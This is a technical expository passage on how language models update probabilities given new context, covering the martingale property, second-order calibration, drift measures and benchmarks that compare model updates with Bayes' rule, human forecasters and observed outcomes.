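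If $p(B)$ varies, even the total of the conditional forecasts can be wrong. Suppose $B$ holds in 20 of 100 cases of one kind and in 80 of 100 cases of another, but a model gives $B$ a probability of 0.8 in each case of the first kind and 0.2 in each case of the second. It also gives "$A$ and $B$" a probability of 0.2 in every case, and both happen in 40 of the 200 cases. The forecasts for $B$ add up to 100 and those for "$A$ and $B$" to 40, so both totals are correct. Dividing the forecast for "$A$ and $B$" by the forecast for $B$ gives conditional forecasts of 0.25 for the first kind and 1 for the second. Over the 100 cases where $B$ holds, these add up to 85, although $A$ happens in only 40 of them.

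A language model also doesn't have to calculate its conditional forecasts by division. It could give calibrated forecasts of 0.30 for rain on the first day and 0.195 for rain on both days, and still answer 0.30 for the second day, rather than 0.65, when the prompt states that it rained on the first.

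## What a model can know about the direction before it sees the context

Suppose someone in the town where it rains on 30% of days has been indoors since morning and is about to find out whether it rained today. They put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.30. That forecast will rise to 0.65 if today was wet and fall to 0.15 if today was dry, so they know in advance which way each observation would move it and roughly how far it will move. But they can't expect a rise or a fall on average, because a 30% chance of going up by 0.35 and a 70% chance of going down by 0.15 cancel out.

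Before a language model sees a news report or a test result, the expected change in its probability for an answer is zero if the model is coherent, as it is for any forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. The direction in which each possible context would move that probability and the expected size of the move depend on what the model knows, and it can get either of them wrong.

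### The martingale property

Let $p = P(H)$ be the present probability of the answer "yes", and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the contexts that might arrive, exactly one of which will. After context $c_i$, a coherent forecaster moves to $P(H \mid c_i)$. Weighting each of these by the chance of that context gives the expected future probability:

$$E[p'] = \sum_i P(c_i)\,P(H \mid c_i) = \sum_i P(H \text{ and } c_i) = P(H) = p .$$

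This is the martingale property. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. The proof assumes that the forecaster's probabilities add up properly, that it will update by conditioning on what it learns, and that the weights are its own probabilities for the contexts.

A rise can be much more likely than a fall even when the expected change is zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose 100 days remain, the risk of a gaffe is the same every day, and his chance of winning is 50%. The daily risk is then about 0.7%. If tomorrow passes without a gaffe, the probability of victory rises from 0.500 to 0.503, and if he makes one, it drops to zero. An observer can be 99% sure that the probability will rise tomorrow,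 even though its expected change is zero.

On the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the same result "conservation of expected evidence". For a single observation $E$ that may or may not occur, it says that

$$P(E)\,\big[P(H \mid E) - P(H)\big] = P(\neg E)\,\big[P(H) - P(H \mid \neg E)\big].$$

In the town, both sides of the equation equal 0.105. The equation limits how much expected evidence can support a belief. If someone is 95% sure of seeing a result that would raise their probability by 2 points, not seeing it has to lower their probability by 38 points.

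The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related rule in 1984, the reflection principle. If $P_0$ is a person's probability now and $P_1$ their probability at some later time, then

$$P_0\big(H \mid P_1(H) = r\big) = r .$$

Someone who learns that tomorrow morning they will be 80% sure of rain should be 80% sure now. Averaging over the possible values of $r$ gives the martingale property again. The equation has the same form as the definition of calibration, with the forecaster's own probability in place of observed frequency. A person who satisfies it therefore expects their later forecasts to be calibrated, much as Dawid's coherent forecaster did.

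The principle has well-known exceptions, and the simplest is memory loss. Suppose a forecaster in the town knows that it rained today, and so gives a 0.65 chance of rain tomorrow, but also knows that they will have forgotten today's weather by morning. They can predict that their forecast will fall to 0.30, but they have no reason to lower it now. William Talbott gave a similar example in 1991: he was sure one evening of what he had eaten for dinner, but would not remember it a year later. Another exception, from David Christensen, involves a drug that convinces people they can fly. In both cases, the person's belief changes for a reason other than new evidence. Like the forecaster, a language model loses evidence when a chat application drops the oldest messages from a long conversation.

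### How far a forecaster expects to move

Although a coherent forecaster can't expect to move up or down on average, it can expect to move. Since $E[p'] = p$, the expected squared change is

$$E\big[(p'-p)^2\big] = E[p'^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E\big[p'(1-p')\big].$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty and is largest at $p = 0.5$. The expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If a forecast of 0.5 is equally likely to become 0.8 or 0.2, its expected squared movement is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. In the town, the expected squared movement is 0.0525, which is also the resolution of the correct rain forecasts in Murphy's formula.

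Augenblick and Rabin turned this equality into a test for people whose evidence nobody else can see. They add up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability over time and compare the total with the fall in uncertainty. The two should match on average, whatever the evidence was. Suppose a forecaster at 0.80 hears from a source that is right 75% of the time, but treats it as if it were right 90% of the time. The forecast goes to 0.97 if the source agrees and 0.31 if it doesn't. The expected squared movement is 0.104, about 50% more than the expected fall in uncertainty of 0.068, so the forecaster moves too much.

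The equality also constrains a single record. For a forecast that starts at 0.5 and runs until the event is settled, the squared movements should sum to 0.25 on average, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that the sum exceeds about 2.07 no more than 5% of the time. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed that limit. They can't set a useful lower limit for one record, because a forecaster watching the gaffe-free politician is right to move in tiny steps.

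In a test of more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. On a large sports betting exchange, price movement came close to equaling the fall in uncertainty after rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise were removed.

The test cannot detect drift in a single step from 0.5. For one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals $(2p-1)(p-p')$, which is zero whenever $p = 0.5$. A forecaster who always goes from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore passes, despite the upward drift. Checking the martingale property directly would catch that forecaster, but it can still miss updates in the wrong direction. Suppose favourable and unfavourable news are equally likely, and a forecaster at 0.5 goes to 0.2 on favourable news and to 0.8 on unfavourable news. The average stays at 0.5, so this forecaster passes, as does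 one who ignores all news. Catching the reversed forecaster requires the outcomes, which would show that events given 0.2 happen 80% of the time.

Noise causes the opposite problem, making a model fail the test even when it reads the evidence correctly. If each recorded probability contains an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess movement is $2\sigma^2$ per step. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would add 0.02, more than a third of the correct movement in the rain example. Language models often give different probabilities when asked the same question twice, so a tester should average several answers before applying the test.

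### Second-order calibration

A model's forecast alone doesn't show how far context might move it. A forecast of 50% could reflect a coin known to be fair or a biased coin whose direction of bias is unknown. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of calibration that separates these cases. A model is second-order calibrated if, among the inputs it doesn't distinguish, its forecast equals the average of the true probabilities and its reported variance equals their variance. For a yes/no question, the model is in effect reporting its own grouping loss.

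Two independent flips of the same coin are enough to reveal the variance of the true probabilities. Suppose half the biased coins land heads 80% of the time and the other half land tails 80% of the time.

| | Coin known to be fair | Biased coin, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forecast after seeing one head | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Forecast after learning the coin's bias | 0.50 | 0.80 or 0.20 |
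| Variance of the true probability | 0 | 0.09 |

The 0.68 comes from Bayes' rule. After one head, the coin favours heads with probability 0.8, so the next flip is heads with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$. The variance is then

$$\hat V = \hat p(\text{heads})\,\big[\hat p(\text{heads} \mid \text{heads}) - \hat p(\text{heads})\big] = 0.5 \times (0.68 - 0.50) = 0.09 .$$

The formula works because the chance of two heads, averaged over the coins, is $E[P^2] = 0.34$, and subtracting the square of the average chance of heads, 0.25, leaves the variance. The paper's title refers to students who copy. A student who knows the material gains nothing from a neighbour's answer, so a model that changes its forecast after seeing one answer must have been missing something about the question.

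Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's forecasts for pairs of answers are calibrated, then its forecast for one answer and the covariance it implies between the two are second-order calibrated. The reverse also holds, and each second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs. The theorem assumes nothing about how the true probabilities vary, but it requires the two answers to be independent draws from the same true distribution for the same input. If the second annotator copied the first, the formula would give $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$ even for a fair coin. Pairs are easy to collect when many people can label one image, but they can't be collected for an election that happens once.

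When a calibrated model of pairs reports a small variance, its forecast is likely to be close to the true probability. If the reported variance is 0.0005, for example, the forecast is within 10 percentage points of the true probability in at least 95% of such cases. That percentage applies to the cases as a group, so the error in any particular case could be larger.

In their main experiment, Johnson and colleagues used photographs that more than 50 people had labelled, so they could compare the reported variance with the actual squared error. They also made a harder version with scrambled images and extra labels. The figures are sums over all the labels.

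| Method | Original task: reported / actual | Harder task: reported / actual |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, better version | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.153 / 0.150 |

The eight networks' error nearly tripled, but their ordinary calibration error was 0.03 on both tasks, and their disagreement didn't reveal the increase either. The method was less reliable on text. A small language model trained on pairs of statements about the digits of π sometimes gave an answer a lower probability after seeing that same answer once, which a calibrated model of pairs never does. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating predictions over all possible pairs of texts.

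*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines an easier requirement, "epistemic calibration", for models that output a distribution over probabilities. Among cases with the same output distribution, the event must happen as often as the mean of that distribution. One outcome per case is enough to check this, but only the mean has to be right, so the rest of the distribution need not match the true probabilities. For example, a model could report a wide spread for fair coins and no spread for a mix of biased coins that land heads half the time overall, with a mean of 0.5 for both, and still pass.

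Even a correct variance doesn't determine which way a given context should move the model's answer. A model that reports a variance of 0.09 for the biased coin could still misread "this coin favours heads" and lower its probability of heads to 0.2. Johnson's procedure gives a direction only when the context is an independent answer to the same question, which can never make that answer less likely.

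The variance measures how much the true probabilities differ given everything in the present input. A new context can add information the input did not contain, so the variance also doesn't limit how far a forecast can move. For a coin known to be fair, the variance is zero, but a report of how the flip came out should still move the forecast from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

### Predictable drift in language models

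The proof of the martingale property requires probabilities that add up correctly, and language models often give probabilities that don't. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges, using a separate session for each question. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833.

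Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, known as a Dutch book. It ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In their experiments with prompts, which used GPT-OSS-120B, adding a news headline about the company increased incoherence, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. When a model's probabilities don't add up, the average of its later forecasts need not equal its current one, even if each piece of evidence moves its forecasts in the right direction. Coherent forecasts can also be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is perfectly coherent.

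He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift while a model reasons. The model works through a question in steps, and a second model, GPT-4o, acts as a judge and assigns a probability after each step. They then fit a line to the changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \text{error},$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability before the change. The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$, which the martingale property requires to be zero. A positive score means that the higher a probability already is, the more it tends to rise, or the less it tends to fall. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

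They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. They ran each model with no special instructions, with instructions to doubt its own view, and with instructions to argue only for that view. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on the forum's questions. A score of 0.103 means that, at each step, the change in a probability of 0.8 is about 5 percentage points more positive than the change in a probability of 0.3. Instructions to doubt lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly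 from zero.

On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the drift harms the forecasts. He et al. did not establish the same relationship for paper decisions.

The score misses some kinds of drift. If a model added 5 points to every probability, $\beta_0$ would absorb the change and the slope would still be zero. Independent random errors in the judge's probabilities can't explain the positive results, because an error that makes the starting probability too high also makes the next change look too low, which pushes the slope down. A more serious concern is that the judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after reading each step. The drift could therefore reflect how readily GPT-4o is persuaded by one-sided reasoning as well as any change in the tested model's answer distribution.

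*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities on multiple-choice questions instead of a judge. A model answers the same question many times in a row within one text, so its earlier answers are in the context each time. If the answers all express one stable belief, the average answer distribution should stay the same from first to last.

Llama-3.1-8B's answer distribution shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift either by putting a few answers from separate runs into the prompt or by fine-tuning the model so that its early distributions matched its later ones. Both methods worked on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. On the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, they tried only putting answers into the prompt, which also helped.

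Reducing drift did not always improve calibration. With five earlier answers in the prompt, fine-tuning reduced Llama's expected calibration error from 0.197 to 0.067 on a set of common-sense questions, but on a set of general-knowledge questions, it raised OLMo-3-7B's error from 0.151 to 0.299. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian inference but doesn't make a model well calibrated, since the model's answer distribution could be stable but wrong.

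### Naming the decisive information in advance

Neither experiment tests whether a model can predict which way a particular context would move it. To do that in practice, a model would first have to identify the contexts that matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

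For each basketball game, a model read scouting reports on both teams and predicted the cruxes. The same model then made nine forecasts from those reports, and Reber and colleagues extracted the actual cruxes by comparing every pair of forecasts. They grouped paraphrases and measured how many groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. The overlap was smaller than when they randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels. For one game, the model had predicted that free-throw performance might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

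The result held across four model families and three definitions of similarity. The evidence is weaker on the Metaculus questions, where the model naming the cruxes saw only the question and the forecasts drew on web searches. Reber and colleagues also mention a concurrent benchmark, CruxBench, which scores a named crux by how far its resolution moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for choosing the time of the resolution at random.

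These experiments concern which questions matter, so they don't show whether a model would get the direction right if given the question. A model might fail to mention turnovers but still answer correctly that forcing more of them helps a team win.

### Whether a violation shows irrationality

A perfectly rational forecaster can appear to drift if the tester's contexts are not a fair sample. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of a disease, a positive test raises it to 80%, a negative one lowers it to 20%, and the two results are equally likely. If nine in ten prompts in a benchmark contain a positive result, the correct forecast rises by 24 points on average. The martingale property still holds, because it applies to the average weighted by the results' actual probabilities. A tester who collects news articles after an event can create the same bias, since events that happened usually get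 more coverage than events that didn't.

Augenblick and Rabin's standard case is a forecaster whose starting probability matches the true one. Suppose instead that a coherent forecaster starts out underconfident, giving 0.7 to events that happen 75% of the time and 0.3 to events that happen 25% of the time. As evidence comes in, its high forecasts will rise on average and its low ones will fall, which gives a positive Martingale Score. So some of the entrenchment that He and colleagues found could be the correction of underconfident starting probabilities. Their data give mixed evidence for this. Reasoning moved the judge's probabilities slightly closer to the truth on average, but the forecasting set-ups with the strongest drift were the least accurate.

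A forecaster who knows that someone selected the evidence has less excuse for shifting in a predictable direction. For example, a juror who expects the defence lawyer to present only favourable facts should allow for that in advance, so that hearing the lawyer does not, on average, make the defendant seem more innocent. A language model can make the same allowance only if its prompt or training includes information about how the context was chosen.

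Kim and colleagues found that a model's sixth answer in a list has a different distribution from its first. The contexts in their experiment are the model's own earlier answers, drawn from its own probabilities, so unfair sampling can't explain the drift. But the drift is compatible with coherent probabilities. A language model that generates text one token at a time assigns a probability to every possible sequence, so its present probability that the sixth answer will be B always equals the average of its later probabilities for that event. The drift would be reasonable for a model predicting how lists of letters usually continue, but it is a fault if we want each answer to express the same belief about the question.

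The clearest test of incoherence compares the model's present forecast with the average of its forecasts after each possible test result, weighted by the probability the model gives that result. A tester can ask the model for all of these numbers. Suppose it forecasts 0.5 now, gives a positive result a 60% chance, and forecasts 0.8 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one. The weighted average is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$, ten percentage points above the present forecast. These four numbers are incoherent regardless of how often positive results occur in the benchmark or in the world, though the calculation can't show which of them is wrong.

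## Tests of whether language models move the right way on evidence

A tester needs a standard for the correct shift to show that a model's shift is wrong, and not just inconsistent with its other answers. Researchers have used several standards, all of them incomplete.

| Standard for the true shift | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on numbers in the prompt | The exact true shift | How the model handles evidence of unknown strength |
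| Shifts in human forecasts | Whether the model reacts to news as people do | Whether the people reacted correctly |
| The model's own starting probability and likelihoods | Whether its answers fit together | Whether they fit the facts |
| Later outcomes | Whether shifts are right on average | The true shift in any one case |
| Controlled changes to a case | The direction in each case | The correct size |

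### Probabilities that follow from the text

If a bag contains 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the chance of drawing a red one is 99/197, or just over 50%. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether models' token probabilities match such chances. Their prompt describes the bag and says that someone took out a marble, leaving the model to supply the colour. With these numbers, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

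They tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier on 165,000 problems about colours and 33,600 word problems, such as which species of tree a lightning bolt struck. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is zero when the model's distribution is correct and grows with the amount of probability that must be moved to correct it. The models' errors ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 on colours and from 0.48 to 0.62 on word problems. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option had lower errors than every model, at 0.15 on colours and 0.17 on word problems.

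These scores compare single distributions, but we can also infer from the models' habits how their answers would shift. Suppose the bag changes from 17 red and 99 blue marbles to 99 red and 17 blue, so that the chance of red rises from 0.15 to 0.85. A model that puts all its probability on the colour with the larger number would go from 0 to 1, which is the right direction but too far. It would not move if red went from 60% of the marbles to 90%. A model that always picks the colour named first would ignore both changes. GPT-4o-mini had both habits, depending on the wording. When the prompt named purple first and white second, the model favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, but when white came first, it tended to favour the colour with the larger number.

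As in the biased-coin example, a model can fail this test and still state the correct probability when asked. Training models to follow instructions seems to have contributed to the problem. It concentrated their probability so much that its spread, measured by entropy, was about half what it should have been.

Newer models still have the problem when they answer without reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a task simple enough for the researchers to calculate the correct probabilities exactly. Across model families and release years, models that did not reason first did not reliably match those probabilities, and their answers over a series of experiments were inconsistent with one another.

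The correct size of a shift also depends on how much evidence the starting answer is based on. Suppose two people think a machine succeeds 70% of the time, one after watching 10 trials and the other after watching 100. They then watch 16 more trials, and four succeed. If they pool all the trials they have seen, the first person's estimate should drop to 42%, and the second person's only to 64%.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies this idea to nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. The researchers led each model to the same prediction in different ways, such as by giving it a list of outcomes, a summary of them or a stated rate. They then added the same 16 observations each time and calculated from the size of the shift how many observations the starting belief was worth. For an ideal observer, this equals the number of observations already seen. For the models, it depended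 less on the amount of evidence than on the form the evidence took and how the researchers asked for the prediction. Two equally accurate answers can therefore shift by different amounts, and if both were based on the same evidence, at least one shift must be the wrong size.

### Human forecasters

Most news doesn't include numbers that determine how far a forecast should move. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, therefore compared models with people. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes/no question from the forecasting site Metaculus with a news update. At least 100 people had forecast each question. To find relevant news, the researchers looked for new comments on a question, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article most similar to the comment.

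A model answered each question twice, once as of the day the question opened and once as of the day of the news, with the headline in the prompt. Let $\Delta_p$ be the change in the model's probability and $\Delta_h$ the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period. The score is

$$\mathrm{MDA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\tilde\Delta_p^{(i)}) = \operatorname{sign}(\tilde\Delta_h^{(i)})\big],$$

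where MDA stands for mean directional accuracy and the tilde means that changes below a chosen threshold count as zero. Each change is therefore "up", "down" or "still", and the score is the share of cases in which the model and the crowd get the same label. This is directional agreement with "still" as a third possibility.

Yuan and colleagues tested three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three ordinary models from the same families. These are the results for the larger models.

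| Model | From stated probabilities | From token probabilities | Asked for up, down or still |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.25 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | not reported |

Random guessing among the three labels would agree with the crowd a third of the time, so the models' probabilities did no better than guessing, and the ordinary models did worse. Yet Yuan and colleagues conclude that models "often track the correct update direction".

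The evidence for that claim is in the last column, which covers the models' answers when they were shown the news and asked directly whether it should move the forecast up, down or not at all ("still"). Agreement was clearly better than chance but below one half, and some of it may reflect caution, because the larger models favoured "still". These answers are closer to a reported shift than to a model shift, since the model labels how the news should change a forecast without making a forecast itself. These small models were better at naming the direction than at moving their own probabilities in it.

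The scoring rule may also make the agreement from stated probabilities look worse than it is. The models stated their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, but the threshold for a change was zero. If the crowd moved from 60% to 61% and the model stayed at 6, this counted as a miss, just as if the model had dropped to 2. An agreement of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean the model moved the wrong way in 65% of cases. The token probabilities measure the model's confidence in whatever answer it wrote, so they would miss a change from a confident "no" to an equally confident "yes".

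Yuan and colleagues found that the models shifted their probabilities too little. The mean squared difference between the model's shift and the crowd's was 0.023 to 0.027, or a typical gap of about 15 to 17 points. The researchers converted the crowd's forecasts to a scale on which certainty is 0.73 rather than 1, so these are not ordinary percentage points. They define calibration as the squared distance between the model's probability and the crowd's, without reference to outcomes. This distance grew by 0.021 to 0.025 after the news, as it would if the model's probability stayed the same while the crowd's changed.

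Yuan and colleagues use Metaculus as a standard partly because it is well calibrated. That is weak support for treating the crowd's shifts as correct, because calibrated forecasts can still move in the wrong direction. The crowd had also seen everything published since the question opened, while the model saw one headline. Missing news cannot fully explain the low agreement, because giving the models all the updates in order lowered it further, to 0.32 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.30 for the 8-billion one. The experiment provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026 because it included no model above 8 billion parameters.

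### The model's own probabilities

A tester can also ask the model for its starting probabilities, likelihoods and updated probabilities, and check whether they satisfy Bayes' rule. Like the Martingale Score, this check doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with token probabilities. In one example, the model completes "My favourite author is" with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a sentence in which the speaker prefers reading social observers. For answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, their Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC) is the correlation

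$$\mathrm{BCC} = \mathrm{Corr}\!\left(\ln\frac{q(x \mid c_1)}{q(x \mid c_2)},\; \ln\frac{q(c_1 \mid x)}{q(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{q(c_1)}{q(c_2)}\right)$$

between the shift that the model's likelihoods imply and the shift it actually makes. Nothing in the design of a language model forces the two to match. The likelihoods come from texts that give the author first and the preference second, and the shifts come from texts with the opposite order.

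On 6,460 comparisons, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a 14.8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. It rose steadily with model size, with a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of size, but this doesn't show that large models follow Bayes' rule closely. Depending on the model, 64% to 76% of shifts were in the direction implied by the model's own likelihoods, compared with 50% expected by chance. This share improved more slowly with size than the coefficient did. Between the Llama models with 1.2 and 8 billion parameters, the coefficient rose from 0.66 to 0.74, while the share rose only from 73.8% to 74.7%.

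All the models shifted their odds too little. When the larger Llama model's likelihoods implied a tenfold change in the odds, its odds typically changed about threefold. The correlation coefficient doesn't show this, because it stays the same if every shift shrinks in proportion. Imran and colleagues found that the shortfall was larger for evidence to which the model assigned a low probability, but they don't know the cause.

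The results cover only models that had fewer than 15 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Imran and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They suspect that the study's measure, based on the size of errors, penalized GPT-4 for being more confident.

A good coefficient also doesn't show that the shifts are correct. A model that wrongly associated Shakespeare with social observation and Austen with romance could raise Shakespeare's probability and still score perfectly.

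### Updating and calibration in the same models

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared updating with calibration in the same models. They used 767 medical records that list measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index and state whether the person had diabetes. For each record, they showed the model a random part of the measurements and obtained its probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and obtained a new one. They also asked the model how likely the added measurements would be with and without diabetes, and applied Bayes' rule to its answers to calculate what the new probability should have been.

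The mean squared difference between the model's new probability and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 to 0.25 for the other six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pal and colleagues take the square root of these figures and describe mismatches of about 24% to 50%, while their abstract gives an average difference of up to 30%. Both may be right, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. For example, a model that is off by 100 points in a quarter of cases and exactly right in the rest has an average gap of 25 points, but the square root of its mean squared gap is 50.

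These gaps measure how far a model's answer is from the one Bayes' rule gives, not whether the model moved in the right direction. Suppose a model starts at 0.40 and Bayes' rule gives 0.90. If the model answers 0.60, the gap is 0.30, but the model moved the right way. If Bayes' rule instead gives 0.45 and the model answers 0.35, the gap is only 0.10, but the model moved the wrong way.

Pal and colleagues conclude that calibration is a strong guide to updating. Across the seven models they tested, the rank correlation between calibration and Bayesian consistency was 0.96, which means the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. For updating, this suggests nearly the opposite of their abstract, which says that the inconsistencies appear even in models that are well calibrated on the task. Calibration was a poor guide to whether the models bet in line with their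 own probabilities, with correlations ranging from −0.46 to 0.25.

The correlation of 0.96 describes how seven models happened to compare, so it doesn't contradict the examples of calibrated models that move the wrong way. Part of the correlation comes from the way the researchers calculated the two measures, which both use the probability the model gave after seeing all the measurements. A model that jumps too readily to values near 0 or 1 will be badly calibrated and also far from its Bayesian answer. Testing whether calibration predicts updating would require measuring calibration on separate questions.

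Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis worse with all the measurements than with only some of them. The models may still have moved in the right direction, since a model can also make its prediction worse by moving too far. If the true probability is 0.7, going from 0.5 to 1 is a move in the right direction, but it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.30.

The calculated probabilities also predicted the diagnosis better than the models' direct answers did, again except for GPT-4o. So the models' judgments about the likelihood of each measurement contained useful information that the models did not use when answering directly. However, they had to answer with a single letter, and might have used more of this information if they could have reasoned first. *BASIL* (2025) similarly compares stated and calculated probabilities when a user is pressing the model to agree.

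### Consistency between questions

All these tests assume that a model has one probability for each answer, however the question is asked. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' judgments often violated the basic identities of probability, with systematic errors like those people make.

If a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to one, a new context could lower both. Whether the model seemed to move toward the statement would then depend on which of the two the tester asked about. Keyi Li, Yihao He and Quanyi Li measured this inconsistency on 480 pairs of statements and their negations in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (2026). For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum differed from one by 0.064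 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, it differed by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from its first token. With the first-token method, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. The sum of Qwen's stated probabilities was only 0.054 above one on average because errors in opposite directions cancelled, so an average such as a calibration figure would hide much of the inconsistency.

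More capable models do better on these tests. Keyi Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events summed to almost exactly 1. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but answers from separate conversations often conflicted.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden "werewolf", and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions for each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions.

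Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. As in the umbrella example, how bad each kind of error is determines the probability above which one should act. The researchers could therefore tell the model to act above 33%, tell it that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Weaker models acted at different probabilities depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability to bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

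Smolin and Wilder also used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for its degree of belief, then predicted the other answers from it. This worked well for the most capable models. For the best of them, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of the number inferred from many answers. They draw on a condition that Yamin and colleagues (2026) proposed in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*: if a probability really guides a model's decisions, the decisions should contain no further information about the outcome. Capable models' decisions typically contained little further information.

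These results limit what we can conclude from Pal and colleagues' betting experiment, in which the GPT-4o models often bet against the side their own probabilities favoured. They also suggest that a strong model's stated probability is a reasonable basis for measuring a shift. However, Smolin and Wilder's findings concern the consistency of a model's answers at one moment, because they did not add evidence to a case to see which way the probability moved.

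In one of their experiments, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a tester runs a model once without the evidence and once with it, some of the measured shift may come from this variation rather than the evidence.

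### Outcomes of later experiments

With enough cases, a tester can check whether a model's updates are justified by looking at what turned out to be true. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with published biology experiments. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The researchers held back the experiment that directly tested each hypothesis, showed the model up to 16 related results one at a time, and asked after each result how probable the hypothesis was. The direct experiments supported half the hypotheses.

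Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were poorly calibrated on 2,000 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology, and their probabilities were generally too low. They gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively, but their Brier scores were no better, within the margin of error, than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

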